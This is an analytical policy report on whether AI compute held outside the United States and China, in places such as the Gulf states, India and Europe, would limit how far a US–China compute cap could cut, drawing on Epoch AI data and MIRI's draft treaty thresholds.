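# Would AI Compute Held by Other Countries Limit US–China Compute Cuts?

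## What a US–China compute cap would limit, and why other holders matter

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run AI systems. Most of it comes from specialised chips in data centres, and the United States and China hold most of the world's supply. Several groups of researchers, worried that AI development is outpacing anyone's ability to control it, have proposed that the two governments agree on a compute cap, an upper limit on this computing power. As of early December 2026, Washington and Beijing have agreed on a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue about risks, but not on any limits on chips or training runs.

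Under a US–China compute cap, other governments, cloud companies outside both countries, and developers who publish their models for anyone to download could all keep adding chips. If the US and China cut far enough, they might decide that these other holders had come too close to them and stop cutting. How far they could cut before reaching that point, and whether they would ever reach it, depends first on what the cap would count.

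### Chips, FLOP and the H100-equivalent

Training a modern AI system takes an enormous amount of multiplication and addition. A training program adjusts the system's billions of numerical parameters in small steps as it processes text, images or other data. Developers buy AI chips by the tens of thousands because each chip can do thousands of these calculations at once, while an ordinary processor does only a few.

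A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Total FLOP measures the size of a training run, while FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measures the speed of a chip or data centre. Proposals for caps use both.

Chips vary widely in speed, so analysts usually measure compute in H100-equivalents rather than by counting chips. The H100 is a data-centre chip that Nvidia began selling in 2022. It performs roughly 10^15 (one quadrillion) operations per second in the 16-bit number format common in training. A chip with three times the H100's performance counts as three H100-equivalents. The unit is crude because it leaves out memory and the speed of the links between chips, on which large training runs also depend, and because the conversion changes with the number format. It is good enough for comparing orders of magnitude, though, and the argument about caps depends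 mostly on those.

A single H100 at full speed would need about 32 years to finish a training run of 10^24 FLOP, and a thousand would need about twelve days. Real runs take longer because chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for one another, but developers can still make up for having fewer chips by training for longer.

### Three things a cap could limit

A cap on chip stock would limit the total number of H100-equivalents a country could hold. This is the type of compute cap most like a limit on missiles or warheads, and inspectors could in principle check it by counting chips. But it would not limit how the owner uses the chips, and a modest stock can complete a very large training run given enough time.

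A cap on cluster size would limit how many chips may work together at one site, measured in H100-equivalents or FLOP/s. This would restrict how quickly anyone can train a large model. It would not limit a country's total compute, since the country could build any number of clusters just under the cap, and it would be less effective if developers learn to spread one training run over many small sites.

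The third option, a cap on FLOP per training run, limits the computation used to train any one model. A country could keep all its chips and continue using them to run existing systems for customers. Compliance is hard to check because inspectors have to know what the chips are doing as well as how many there are, and a data centre that serves a chatbot looks much like one that trains a new model.

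*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, July 2026), by two researchers at the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit, compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. The thresholds it found include limits on training runs and on cluster speed, but no national ceiling on chips. Two of the proposals come closest by capping the production of new chips, which limits how fast a stock can grow. Comparing national totals is the natural way to think about a floor on US–China cuts, but the existing proposals mostly limit other things.

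### MIRI's draft agreement

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, think superintelligence, AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, would plausibly lead to human extinction if companies built it on the present course. In November 2025, MIRI's governance team published a full draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The paper proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, while people kept using today's AI.

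The draft relies mainly on compute limits for each training run. It prohibits any new run above 10^24 FLOP, which it calls the Strict Threshold. A developer needs the coalition's approval and must accept monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, but not for smaller runs. The prohibition on additional training of a finished model starts lower, at 10^23 FLOP.

To back this up, the draft would bar anyone from keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, together outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s at full speed would reach the monitored range in about a week and would need roughly two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, so an owner within the chip limit could hide a small run but would struggle to hide a forbidden one. Several such owners working together could hide a forbidden run more easily, and the draft relies on intelligence work, power monitoring, inspections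 and whistleblowers to find them. Inside the monitored sites, inspectors would have continuous physical access to the chips until engineers had developed tamper-resistant on-chip controls.

The thresholds are deliberately low because nobody knows how large a run has to be before the resulting system is dangerous, and Scher and colleagues consider it far worse to set the limit too high than too low. They estimate that two models already public in 2025, the Chinese DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, took about 4 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train. The draft would therefore forbid anyone to repeat training runs that several companies had already completed. It would also restrict research on AI algorithms, since better algorithms produce a more capable model with the same number of FLOP and would make a fixed limit less effective.

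MIRI's team writes that governments lack the political will to sign this, and offers the text as an end point, with a staged path towards it.

### How far the proposals differ

Only four of the eight proposals in Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison specify a threshold: MIRI's draft and three proposals from 2025, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*. The other four deal with verification and leave the number open.

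| Proposal | Training runs prohibited above | Clusters prohibited above | Runs licensed or monitored above | Clusters licensed or monitored above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues (MIRI) | 10^24 FLOP | none given | 10^22 FLOP | 16 H100-equivalents |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | none given | none given | none given |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^19 FLOP/s | 10^25 FLOP | 10^17 FLOP/s |
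| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^20 FLOP/s | 10^25 FLOP | 10^18 FLOP/s |

The strictest and loosest prohibitions on training runs differ by a factor of a thousand, partly because they reflect different policy goals. MIRI wants to stop development at roughly its current level or slightly below, while a 10^27 FLOP limit would allow runs a couple of hundred times the size of DeepSeek-R1's.

Miotti's ceiling on cluster speed equals about 10,000 H100s, and Aguirre's about 100,000. These ceilings also set a minimum time for the largest legal run. Reaching 10^27 FLOP would take a little over three years of uninterrupted work at Miotti's ceiling and just under four months at Aguirre's. The delay would give other governments time to notice the run, which a limit on total FLOP alone does not guarantee.

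The level of the cap also determines who could exceed it undetected. Koopmanschap and Barten calculate that a facility of 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that stands out on satellite images. At 1,000 H100-equivalents, the cooling equipment resembles that of a hospital or supermarket. At 100, the whole installation fits into a 12-metre container. They acknowledge that the figure of 10,000 rests on a single analysis of public imagery. Intelligence agencies may see more, but an owner who actively hides a site might conceal 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents. In either case, MIRI's limit of 16 chips is far too low for satellites to enforce, and it depends on governments knowing where the chips went when they left the factory.

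More firms and governments could violate a stricter cap than a looser one, and each of them would be harder to find.

### Where the diplomacy stands

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping have met three times in 2026, and AI came up each time. In Beijing in May they discussed AI guardrails but signed nothing (Stan 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*).

Xi's state visit to Washington in late September produced the two arrangements that now exist on paper. According to the White House fact sheet described in Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), the governments will hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits (Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence") and open a channel for communicating about incidents. *Urgent* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, reported the same two items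 but described the dialogue as one on AI, with its next round due in November. Neither government has publicly defined an incident. The obvious cases are an AI agent that breaks into the other country's systems, or an attack that one side wrongly takes for the other's work. A hotline for such cases could be very useful, but it would not affect how many chips anyone owns.

The third meeting took place on 19 November in Shenzhen, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Trump told the leaders there that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control and stifle SI", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026). Xi asked for the two countries to coordinate against AI security risks and keep the technology under human control. China's foreign ministry said Trump also called for cooperation, but its account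 contains no specific safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

The day after, Trump announced in Washington that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, but he gave no content, date or process, according to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). His Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions that involve AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks includes this understanding.

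Washington is trying to hold down Chinese compute on its own, with no reciprocal limit on American compute. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported that in the week of the Shenzhen meeting the US Commerce Department again tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. It also reported Bessent's statement that American laboratories must keep their lead. The promise of guardrails was a shift for Trump, who had until then treated almost any regulation as a gift to China, but his government's chip policy makes it hard to read the promise as the start of something larger. Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told AFP before the summit that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", according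 to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

The most recent step applies only to American companies. On 3 December White House officials met six signatories of a domestic AI accord, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and set dates for safety controls. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), each company is to hire an external auditor by the end of the year and adopt minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. The accord's milestones do not cover the quantity of compute. Trump and Xi expect to meet a fourth time in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Florida, where tariffs are the main unresolved issue.

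### Why the outsiders matter

Even if the politics changed and the two governments did want a cap, it might not hold for long if it bound nobody else. MIRI's team roughly estimates that an American pause alone would buy about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a joint American and Chinese pause without enforcement elsewhere would last until the next closest developer caught up, "likely in a couple of years". This is their main reason for wanting a worldwide agreement. The estimate is loose, and they say the distance from today's best systems to superintelligence is unclear. It also assumes a freeze at the present level. If the two countries cut well below that level, outsiders would catch up sooner.

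How much other holders would weaken a cap depends on the kind of cap. At the 2025 price implied by MIRI's figure, the thousand H100s that could break the 10^24 limit in a couple of weeks cost about $31 million, which many firms and nearly every government could afford. If a cap instead cut the two countries' total chip stocks to half of what they hold now, anyone else would find it far harder to match the remaining stocks.

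Nuclear arms control has faced a similar problem. New START, the 2010 US–Russian treaty, capped each side at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, which are roughly those mounted on ready-to-use long-range missiles or attributed to heavy bombers. Britain, France and China kept much smaller arsenals outside the treaty, and officials have cited those arsenals as a reason not to cut further. Whether compute outside the United States and China could be as strong a reason against cuts depends on how much of it there is and who controls it.

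## The states and firms that hold AI compute outside the United States and China

No international body keeps a register of AI chips. Most public estimates of national holdings come from Epoch AI, an American research institute that pieces them together from company accounts, trade statistics and press reports. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts 72% of the AI compute supplied since 2022 in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips that China makes itself. All other countries share the remaining 18% or so.

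These shares come from a database of chip imports that Epoch launched in October 2026 and updated in November. The method works because companies package almost all advanced AI chips in Taiwan, as 何 (2026) reported in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* for a Taiwanese news site. (Packaging joins a processor to its memory.) Customs records show which countries the chips went to from there, and Epoch adds China's domestic production. The records are weaker evidence of where a chip is now, because a server can later cross another border.

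### How large the stock is

Converting shares into numbers of chips requires a world total, and published totals differ. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, an annual statistical report, gives 17.1 million H100-equivalents, growing 3.3-fold a year. *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, Emberson's note for Epoch, gives the same rate since 2022. If the 17.1 million figure is for the end of 2025, growth at that rate would have brought the total to a little over 30 million by mid-2026.

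Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reports that the more than 60 very large AI data centres on Epoch's July 2026 list, some still under construction, total about 12 million H100-equivalents, or roughly 27% of all deployed AI compute. That implies a world total of about 44 million.

| Where the chips stand | Known large clusters, May 2025 | Customs and production records, chips supplied from 2022 to June 2026 | Approximate stock in mid-2026, if the world total was 40 million H100-equivalents |
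|---|---|---|---|
| United States | about 75% | 72% | 29 million |
| China | 15% | about 10% | 4 million |
| India | included in the row below | 1.6% | 0.6 million |
| All other countries together | about 10% | about 16% | 6.5 million |

The May 2025 column comes from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). Third holders' share rose from 10% in that column to about 18% in the current one, but this probably doesn't mean that they gained on the United States and China. The 2025 paper counted large clusters that researchers had identified, while customs records also cover chips that went to small or unpublicised sites.

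Epoch's yearly figures, however, show the United States receiving a growing share of new AI compute. According to Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter that reproduces them, the US share was 60% to 63% in each year from 2022 to 2024, 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026. The share going to all other countries, including China, fell from nearly 40% to 22%. Their stocks of compute are still growing quickly, though. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the compute sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. At that rate, 22% of new compute is about twice as much as 28% was a year earlier.

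### Rankings that count planned clusters

Some published rankings give very different figures. A chart on Voronoi, a site for data charts, ranks the United Arab Emirates second with more than 23 million H100-equivalents, followed by Saudi Arabia with over 7 million and South Korea with about 5.1 million. It lists China with only 400,000. Another Voronoi chart puts the total for the top ten countries at 79 million, nearly twice what the whole world had installed in mid-2026.

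The chart's figures for the Emirates can't be right. It lists about 188,000 chips there, so each one would have to match more than 120 H100s, but Nvidia's GB200, which many of the planned clusters are supposed to use, counts for only about 2.5.

Epoch AI's table of GPU clusters, whose rows closely match the chart's totals, explains the ranking. It lists both existing and planned clusters, with a column that distinguishes them. The planned second phase of a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi accounts for 20 million of the UAE's 23 million. Another 2.5 million comes from Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt project on the same campus, so the ranking appears to count it twice. South Korea's 5.1 million comes from a single planned site. Hardly any of the compute that puts these countries above China exists yet, and the Chinese figure is far too low because it covers only the clusters that Epoch could identify.

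| Country | Project | Planned H100-equivalents | Target year |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi, including Stargate UAE | 20 million | 2030 |
| South Korea | 3 GW site in the south-west | 5.1 million | 2028 |
| Saudi Arabia | DataVolt's 1.5 GW campus at Neom | 5.1 million | 2031 |
| Saudi Arabia | Humain's 500 MW programme | 1.5 million | 2030 |
| France | Fluidstack's 1 GW campus | 1.3 million | 2028 |
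| France | Sesterce's three sites | 1.1 million | 2028 |
| India | Reliance's 1 GW site in Gujarat | 1.1 million | 2027 |

Epoch calculated all of these figures from announcements, and it calls the Abu Dhabi number "a very rough estimate". It started from the stated power supply and assumed how efficient chips would be by the completion date. At 20 million H100-equivalents for 5 gigawatts, each would draw 250 watts. Koopmanschap and Barten put the figure for a present-day facility at about 1,000 watts. The Indian project, due in 2027, works out at roughly 900 watts, and a 5-gigawatt campus at that efficiency would hold about 5.5 million H100-equivalents.

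The International Energy Agency forecasts that data centres worldwide will use about 945 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, up from 415 in 2024, according to the Indian news site ABP Live. The United States accounts for 240 of the increase, China for 175 and Europe for 45, which leaves about 70 for everyone else. The Abu Dhabi, South Korean and Reliance projects alone would use 79 terawatt-hours a year at full power, or around 50 at two-thirds power. Either the forecast is too low or much of the planned capacity will be built late or not at all.

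The Abu Dhabi campus might matter less than its size suggests, even once finished. Its 20 million H100-equivalents would equal about half of today's world stock, but about 3% of the 2030 stock if the world total doubled every year, which would be slower than the recent rate. If a cap froze the American and Chinese stocks, the campus's share would be larger because the world total would stay close to today's.

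The US Federal Reserve (2026) avoided the problem by drawing two charts from Epoch's cluster data, one for capacity up to July 2025 and one for plans up to 2030. It labelled the Chinese points as lower bounds and left China out of the second chart because too little is known about its plans.

### The main holders, country by country

American companies already run data centres in the Gulf. In March 2026, Iranian drones damaged two Amazon facilities in the Emirates and infrastructure at a third in Bahrain, according to Freedom Bunker's *Fueling Next Wave Of Innovation* (2026). According to an article Epoch published the following month, a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz probably wouldn't derail the worldwide buildout, but could slow data-centre expansion and disrupt Gulf investment in AI.

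The Emirati and Saudi governments are partners in the largest AI compute projects in their countries. G42, an Abu Dhabi company, is building a 5-gigawatt campus, and in May 2025 the US Commerce Department announced that work had started on its first gigawatt. Saudi Arabia's Humain planned to begin with 18,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, equivalent to about 45,000 H100s, or 3% of the total it aims to reach.

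France has the largest European plans in Epoch's table. A 1-gigawatt Fluidstack campus with French and Emirati funding would serve Mistral, the French AI developer. Epoch couldn't tell whether the campus's advertised 500,000 chips are single processors or packages of two, which could change the total by a factor of two. Sesterce, a French cloud company, promised 500,000 chips at two sites in eastern France by 2028, but Epoch counted 300,000 because the stated power supply didn't fit the higher number. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* describes the installed capacity of the United Kingdom, Germany and Japan as marginal, although all three were leading countries in traditional supercomputing. All countries other than the United States and China together held about 10% of the performance in that count.

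The gap between planned power and counted chips is even wider in South Korea. Epoch records a site of up to 3 gigawatts there, with no known user, that would cost as much as $35 billion "if completed as envisioned by its backers". Voronoi's ranking, which includes planned sites, lists just over 20,000 chips for the country, or about 50,000 H100-equivalents if they are GB200-class.

India is the only country outside the United States and China for which these sources give a current share of AI compute. ABP Live, drawing on Epoch's data, puts it at 1.6%, which would be about 640,000 H100-equivalents in mid-2026. By Epoch's count, Broadcom, which produces AI chips for Google, shipped about three times as much in the third quarter of 2026. India's data-centre capacity of all kinds was about 1.5 gigawatts in 2025 and could reach 10 by 2030. Google, Amazon and Microsoft have announced more than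 $67.5 billion of investment in India, so American companies would own much of this growth.

Malaysia probably hosts a significant amount of AI compute, but most of the evidence is about investment. NextShark's *U.S. limits AI chip sales to four Southeast Asian countries* reports that the government has approved 385.7 billion ringgit (about $95 billion) of data-centre investment since 2021. *Como empresas de IA da China contornam sanções para obter chips* (2026), from the Brazilian news site iG, says that $559 billion has gone into Malaysian AI infrastructure since February 2025. These figures are hard to reconcile, and the larger one looks like an error. The approved total also isn't broken down into AI and ordinary data centres, and approved projects take years to build.

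Israel is a newer entrant. Nvidia plans to deploy more than 200,000 GPUs there by 2030 with four cloud companies, according to Freedom Bunker. At the GB200's rating, this would be about half a million H100-equivalents, or more if most are next-generation Rubin chips.

### Location, ownership and use

Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the compute it could track at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The figures come from its *AI Chip Owners* dataset, which assigns chips to owners using company disclosures and analysts' estimates. The dataset doesn't record where the chips are, and Epoch AI notes in the documentation that large American cloud companies often build abroad.

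Comparing the two datasets gives a rough idea of how much compute the five firms hold in third countries. At the end of 2025 the United States hosted about 70% of the world's AI compute, and the five firms owned 71% of the world total. Other companies, such as xAI, also own chips in the United States. For each percentage point of world compute that these others hold there, the five must hold about one more point abroad. If the others have 5% of world compute in the United States, the five have about 6% abroad, or a third of everything outside the United States and China. If the others have 10%, the five own more than half of the compute outside the two countries. The two datasets use different methods, so this is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, but it suggests that a large part of third-country compute belongs to firms under US law.

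The ownership data don't show how much compute Emirati, French or Japanese firms hold. The 29% that the five don't own is split among Chinese buyers, xAI, the cloud company CoreWeave and a large group labelled "Other".

Counting compute by user instead of owner also changes who appears to hold it. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of the compute they use from Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave, Amazon and Google, so a count by owner would show them holding almost none. Epoch AI now estimates use separately, and its *AI Chip Users Documentation* covers the compute that leading developers use for research, training and running their models. Companies also use compute in other countries. iG reports that the Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, estimated in October that Chinese companies would be getting about 24% of China's compute from data centres abroad by the end of 2026.

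| Data centre | Location | Owner | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| American cloud company's site in Abu Dhabi, rented to an Emirati developer | Emirates | United States | Emirates |
| Stargate UAE, as planned | Emirates | Emirati and American partners | OpenAI |
| Planned 300 MW site in New Jersey of Nebius, a cloud company with headquarters in Amsterdam | United States | Netherlands | Any cloud customer |
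| Malaysian company's site, rented to a Chinese developer | Malaysia | Malaysia | China |

Suppose the site in the first row has 100,000 H100-equivalents, and its American owner rents 80% of them to the Emirati developer and the rest to customers in the United States. A count by location assigns all 100,000 to the Emirates, while a count by owner assigns them all to the United States. A count by user assigns 80,000 to the Emirates and 20,000 to the United States. A cap by owner would require the American company to give up chips elsewhere to make room for the site, but a cap by location would not. Enforcing a cap by user would depend on rental contracts that cloud companies rarely disclose.

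The percentages also don't show who could switch the site off. The US government could order the company to end the contract, and the company could lock the developer out remotely. The Emirati government controls the land and the power supply, and in a serious dispute it could seize the chips or stop the owner from removing them. An owner who had lost the site could still withhold replacement parts and software updates, which would gradually reduce its value. The developer could copy its trained model and continue on other chips. The owner's government probably has the most influence in normal times, but physical control could matter more in a crisis.

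Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, found the same split between headquarters and location across the whole AI supply chain, from materials to services. Firms headquartered in Switzerland hold nine of the recorded positions, while Swiss territory hosts one. Vietnamese firms hold one position, but Vietnam hosts four. They conclude that neither a headquarters nor a site is enough by itself to establish government control. The US government gives ownership considerable weight in its export policy, since its new licence requirement for advanced chips sent to Malaysia and four other countries exempts subsidiaries of American firms, according to UA.News' *US tightens oversight of remote access to AI chips*.

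### When a third holder counts as comparable

No third country holds nearly as much AI compute as the United States. All the compute in the "other countries" row adds up to less than a quarter of the American stock.

Counted by location, all third countries together have almost twice as much compute as China. A single country would need more than half of that total to match China, and India has about a sixth as much as China. But China's total is uncertain because Chinese buyers have obtained many chips in violation of US export controls. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000, about a third of all Chinese compute. Adding that range to roughly 1.2 million from legal imports and domestic production gives China between 1.5 and 2.8 million at the end of 2025.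 A third party with one million would have had two-thirds of China's compute at the low end and little more than a third at the high end.

Smuggling also distorts estimates of the compute held by other countries. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At around $31,000 per H100, the $3.2 billion gap would be on the order of 100,000 H100-equivalents, which could appear in either country's total depending on whose customs records an analyst uses. An error of that size would be negligible in an estimate of US compute but serious in an estimate of Malaysia's.

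Comparing estimates from different dates can be just as misleading. The stock of AI compute is growing 3.3 times a year, so an estimate made six months after another will be 1.8 times larger even if nothing else has changed. Epoch's ownership figures count chips when the vendor delivers them, often to a company that assembles servers, and installing them can then take weeks or months. A country that has just received a large shipment may therefore rank above one that is running more chips.

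H100-equivalents also leave out memory and chip-to-chip links. Epoch's version of the unit measures peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic. Epoch estimates that total 8-bit compute grew 2.6 times over the past year, while the capacity to run AI agents, which depends on memory and chip-to-chip links, grew 4.6 times. A holder with older chips can therefore match a rival in H100-equivalents but fall well behind in the work its chips can do. Unconverted chip counts are an even worse measure. Banyan Hill reports that China received about 18% of the world's AI chips but less than 10% of the compute.

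Epoch gives a range for each of its ownership estimates. Much of the uncertainty is about how many chips Nvidia sold in total, and an error in that total would shift every owner's figure in the same direction. Two companies' ranges can therefore overlap even when there is little doubt about which one has more.

A twofold error in estimating another holder's compute hardly affects how that holder compares with today's American stock. The error would matter much more if a cap cut the American and Chinese stocks to a few million H100-equivalents each, because the largest holder outside the two countries could then have either a quarter of the cap or half of it.

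## How third holdings could set a floor

The United States or China could refuse to cut its compute any further for at least three reasons, each of which would set the floor at a different level. It might want to stay well ahead of every other single holder. It might fear that friends of the other party would add their chips to the other party's. Or it might conclude that someone outside the cap could build a dangerous system anyway, so giving up more chips would not improve safety.

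### Margin, alliances and futility

A government that wants a margin over third holders compares its own stock with that of the largest one. If the two parties hold 10 million H100-equivalents each and the largest outsider holds 1 million, each party's lead is ten to one. If both parties cut to 2 million, that lead falls to two to one, even if the outsider buys no chips. The lead matters because the holder of more chips can train larger models and run more copies of them. Scher and Thiergart (2024) note in an earlier MIRI report, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, that better algorithms help everyone, so whoever has the most compute may still have the most capable systems.

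A government that worries about alliances adds up the chips of every country that might side with its rival. The total can be large even if each ally holds few. Beijing would probably count France, Japan and Britain on the American side, while Washington would look at the foreign data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. The total also matters more as the cap falls, because the allies' stock stays the same while the American and Chinese stocks shrink.

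The futility argument depends on whether an outsider has enough chips to build the system that the two governments want to prevent, not on any ratio. Cutting American or Chinese stocks doesn't change whether it has enough. Scher and colleagues similarly argue that the risk from chips that inspectors have failed to find comes from their absolute number, whatever their share of the world's stock.

But an outsider that could build such a system might not do it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that without a cap the United States and China each have a 10% chance of building it and one outsider has a 5% chance. The chance that at least one of them builds it is about 23%, and a cap that stops the United States and China lowers it to 5%. Even if the cap tempted the outsider and tripled its chance to 15%, the world would still be safer than without the cap. To cancel most of the cap's benefit, outsiders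 would need more than the chips. The chance that one of them builds the system under the cap would have to be nearly as high as the chance that any of the three would build it without one.

This calculation assumes that the system is equally dangerous whoever builds it, which is MIRI's view of superintelligence. A government that mainly fears a working weapon in hostile hands would see an outsider's system as more dangerous than its own, and would again want a margin. Even a government that shares MIRI's view could be tempted to break the agreement. Scher and colleagues expect that leaders may one day weigh the risk of a secret project succeeding despite the agreement against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

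### The "next closest actor"

MIRI argues that a US–China deal without global enforcement would be futile because the "next closest actor" would undo it, probably within a couple of years. Its only reference for this estimate is a page of country trends from Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models. The estimate therefore probably reflects how far other countries' models trail the best ones, not how many chips those countries have.

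If chips were the only constraint, outsiders could catch up much faster. Scher and Thiergart use the example of a training run that achieves 40% of its chips' peak speed. At that rate, 10,000 H100s could repeat DeepSeek-R1's training run in less than two weeks. India's roughly 640,000 H100-equivalents, all working together, could complete a run of 10^27 FLOP, the loosest limit in any of the proposals, in about six and a half weeks. In practice they couldn't all work together, because they are spread across many data centres and serve many customers, but a tenth of them could complete the run in about fifteen months.

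Most third countries seem to lack a large training effort. A chart by the commentator Dror Poleg, based on Epoch's database of notable models, shows the United States and China accounting for nearly all of the estimated compute behind frontier models as of August 2026. The database covers only selected models, and the chart divides a multinational model's compute equally among the countries involved. Still, third countries have close to a fifth of the world's AI compute and apparently use very little of it to train leading models. The same is partly true of the United States and China, because Epoch AI finds that a large part of the world's AI compute is not used by the top laboratories. A country's total stock of chips is therefore a poor guide to the size of any one project.

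Two years therefore seems a reasonable guess for a country that has chips but would have to assemble researchers, data and a large cluster. A country with a strong developer and a big cluster could be quicker. But outsiders have so far been able to learn from American and Chinese models. If those models stopped improving, outsiders might still reach today's level on schedule, which is all MIRI's estimate covers, but they would have to make further advances on their own. Delay does help outsiders in one way, because the FLOP needed for a given capability falls about threefold each year, according to an estimate cited by Scher and colleagues.

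If a lack of know-how is holding outsiders back, a deeper cut by the two parties would hardly speed them up unless it drove researchers and money abroad. The estimate would then be a good reason to bring outsiders into the agreement, but a weak reason to keep more chips. Scher and colleagues expect that a coalition led by Washington and Beijing could attract nearly all other states by offering security and access to AI infrastructure, and could sanction those that hesitated.

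### What the cuts would do

Suppose the world has 100 units of compute, of which the United States has 75, China 15 and everyone else 10. These round numbers are illustrative, but they are close to what Epoch AI found in May 2025 when it counted large clusters.

If both parties cut by the same percentage, China would fall to the others' level after a cut of one-third, when it has 10 units left and the United States has 50. The United States would reach that level only after a cut of about 87%, when China is down to 2. So China would reach its floor much earlier, and the cuts would stop there unless the United States continued alone.

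If both parties instead accept a ceiling of 15 units, the United States gives up 80% of its stock and China gives up nothing. The American stock falls from 7.5 times the others' combined stock to 1.5 times, while China's stays at 1.5 times.

Alliances widen the difference between the two formulas. If every outsider sided with the United States, China would now face 85 units with 15 of its own, a ratio of almost six to one. Under the common ceiling it would face 25 with 15, and the ceiling would have to drop to about 2 units before China was as badly outnumbered as it is now. If both parties halved their stocks instead, China would face 47.5 units with 7.5, slightly worse than today. The worst case for the United States is that every outsider sides with China. The United States would then have 75 units against 25 today, but 15 against 25 under the common ceiling. China therefore has good reasons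 to prefer equal ceilings, and the United States has good reasons to prefer equal percentages.

Outsiders would also keep buying chips. The time they need to reach a given level is the logarithm of the required multiple divided by the logarithm of their yearly growth factor:

| Yearly growth of outsiders' stock | From 10 units to 15 | From 10 units to 75 |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3-fold | about 4 months | about 20 months |
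| 2.5-fold | about 5 months | about 26 months |
| 2-fold | about 7 months | about 35 months |

The fastest rate is the growth of the world total since 2022 in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The middle rate is the recent growth in quarterly compute sales, according to Epoch AI. If sales keep growing at that pace, the growth rate of the total stock eventually approaches it. The slowest rate, doubling, is close to the recent growth in new chips going to countries other than the United States, so it may be the most realistic of the three. On these figures, outsiders would reach a ceiling of 15 units within months. Even if the United States froze its stock at 75, they would match it in two or three years.

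All three rates come from a world without a cap. A cap would leave suppliers looking for new customers, which could speed outsiders up, but restrictions on chip supply could slow them down.

### Who counts as an outsider

The 10 units in the example belong to many governments and companies with no common policy. Treating them as one holder makes sense if they might all side with the same rival, but little sense for a government that wants a margin over the next strongest country.

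The distinction matters more with Epoch's latest shares. The last column of the table covers only India, which has 1.6%, although another third country may well have more.

| | Illustrative holdings (75, 15 and 10) | Latest shares (72, 10 and 18) | Latest shares, counting only India outside the two parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal percentage cut after which outsiders match China | 33% | none, they are already ahead | 84% |
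| Equal percentage cut after which outsiders match the United States | 87% | 75% | 98% |
| American cut under a common ceiling at China's present level | 80% | 86% | 86% |
| Outsiders' stock as a multiple of each party's stock under that ceiling | 0.67 | 1.8 | 0.16 |

If China compared itself with all third countries together, it would have reached its floor before the talks began, but it could cut by more than 80% and still have as much compute as India.

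The totals are uncertain. Epoch's median estimate is that chips smuggled into China made up about 4% of the world stock at the end of 2025. If customs records place those chips in third countries, China and third countries each actually hold about 14%. The shares also depend on how the cap assigns chips. If American firms own a third of the compute in third countries and the cap counts chips by owner, third countries' share falls from 18% to 12%.

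Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* assumes that by 2031 China will have around 15% of global compute, Europe around 5%, and all other countries except the United States around 11% combined. If the US and China cut their compute by the same proportion, China would fall to Europe's level after a cut of about two-thirds, and to the combined level of the other countries after a cut of little more than a quarter. Even Europe counts as a single holder only if its governments act together.

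Third countries could, however, pool their compute. Scher and Thiergart describe how 20 data centres with 5,000 H100s each might share a training run that would otherwise need one site with 100,000. They expect distributed training to become practical at a cost a government would accept, such as 30% extra. Several medium-sized countries could then train a model that none could train alone, but they would have to agree on who controls it.

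### Stopping and joining ratios

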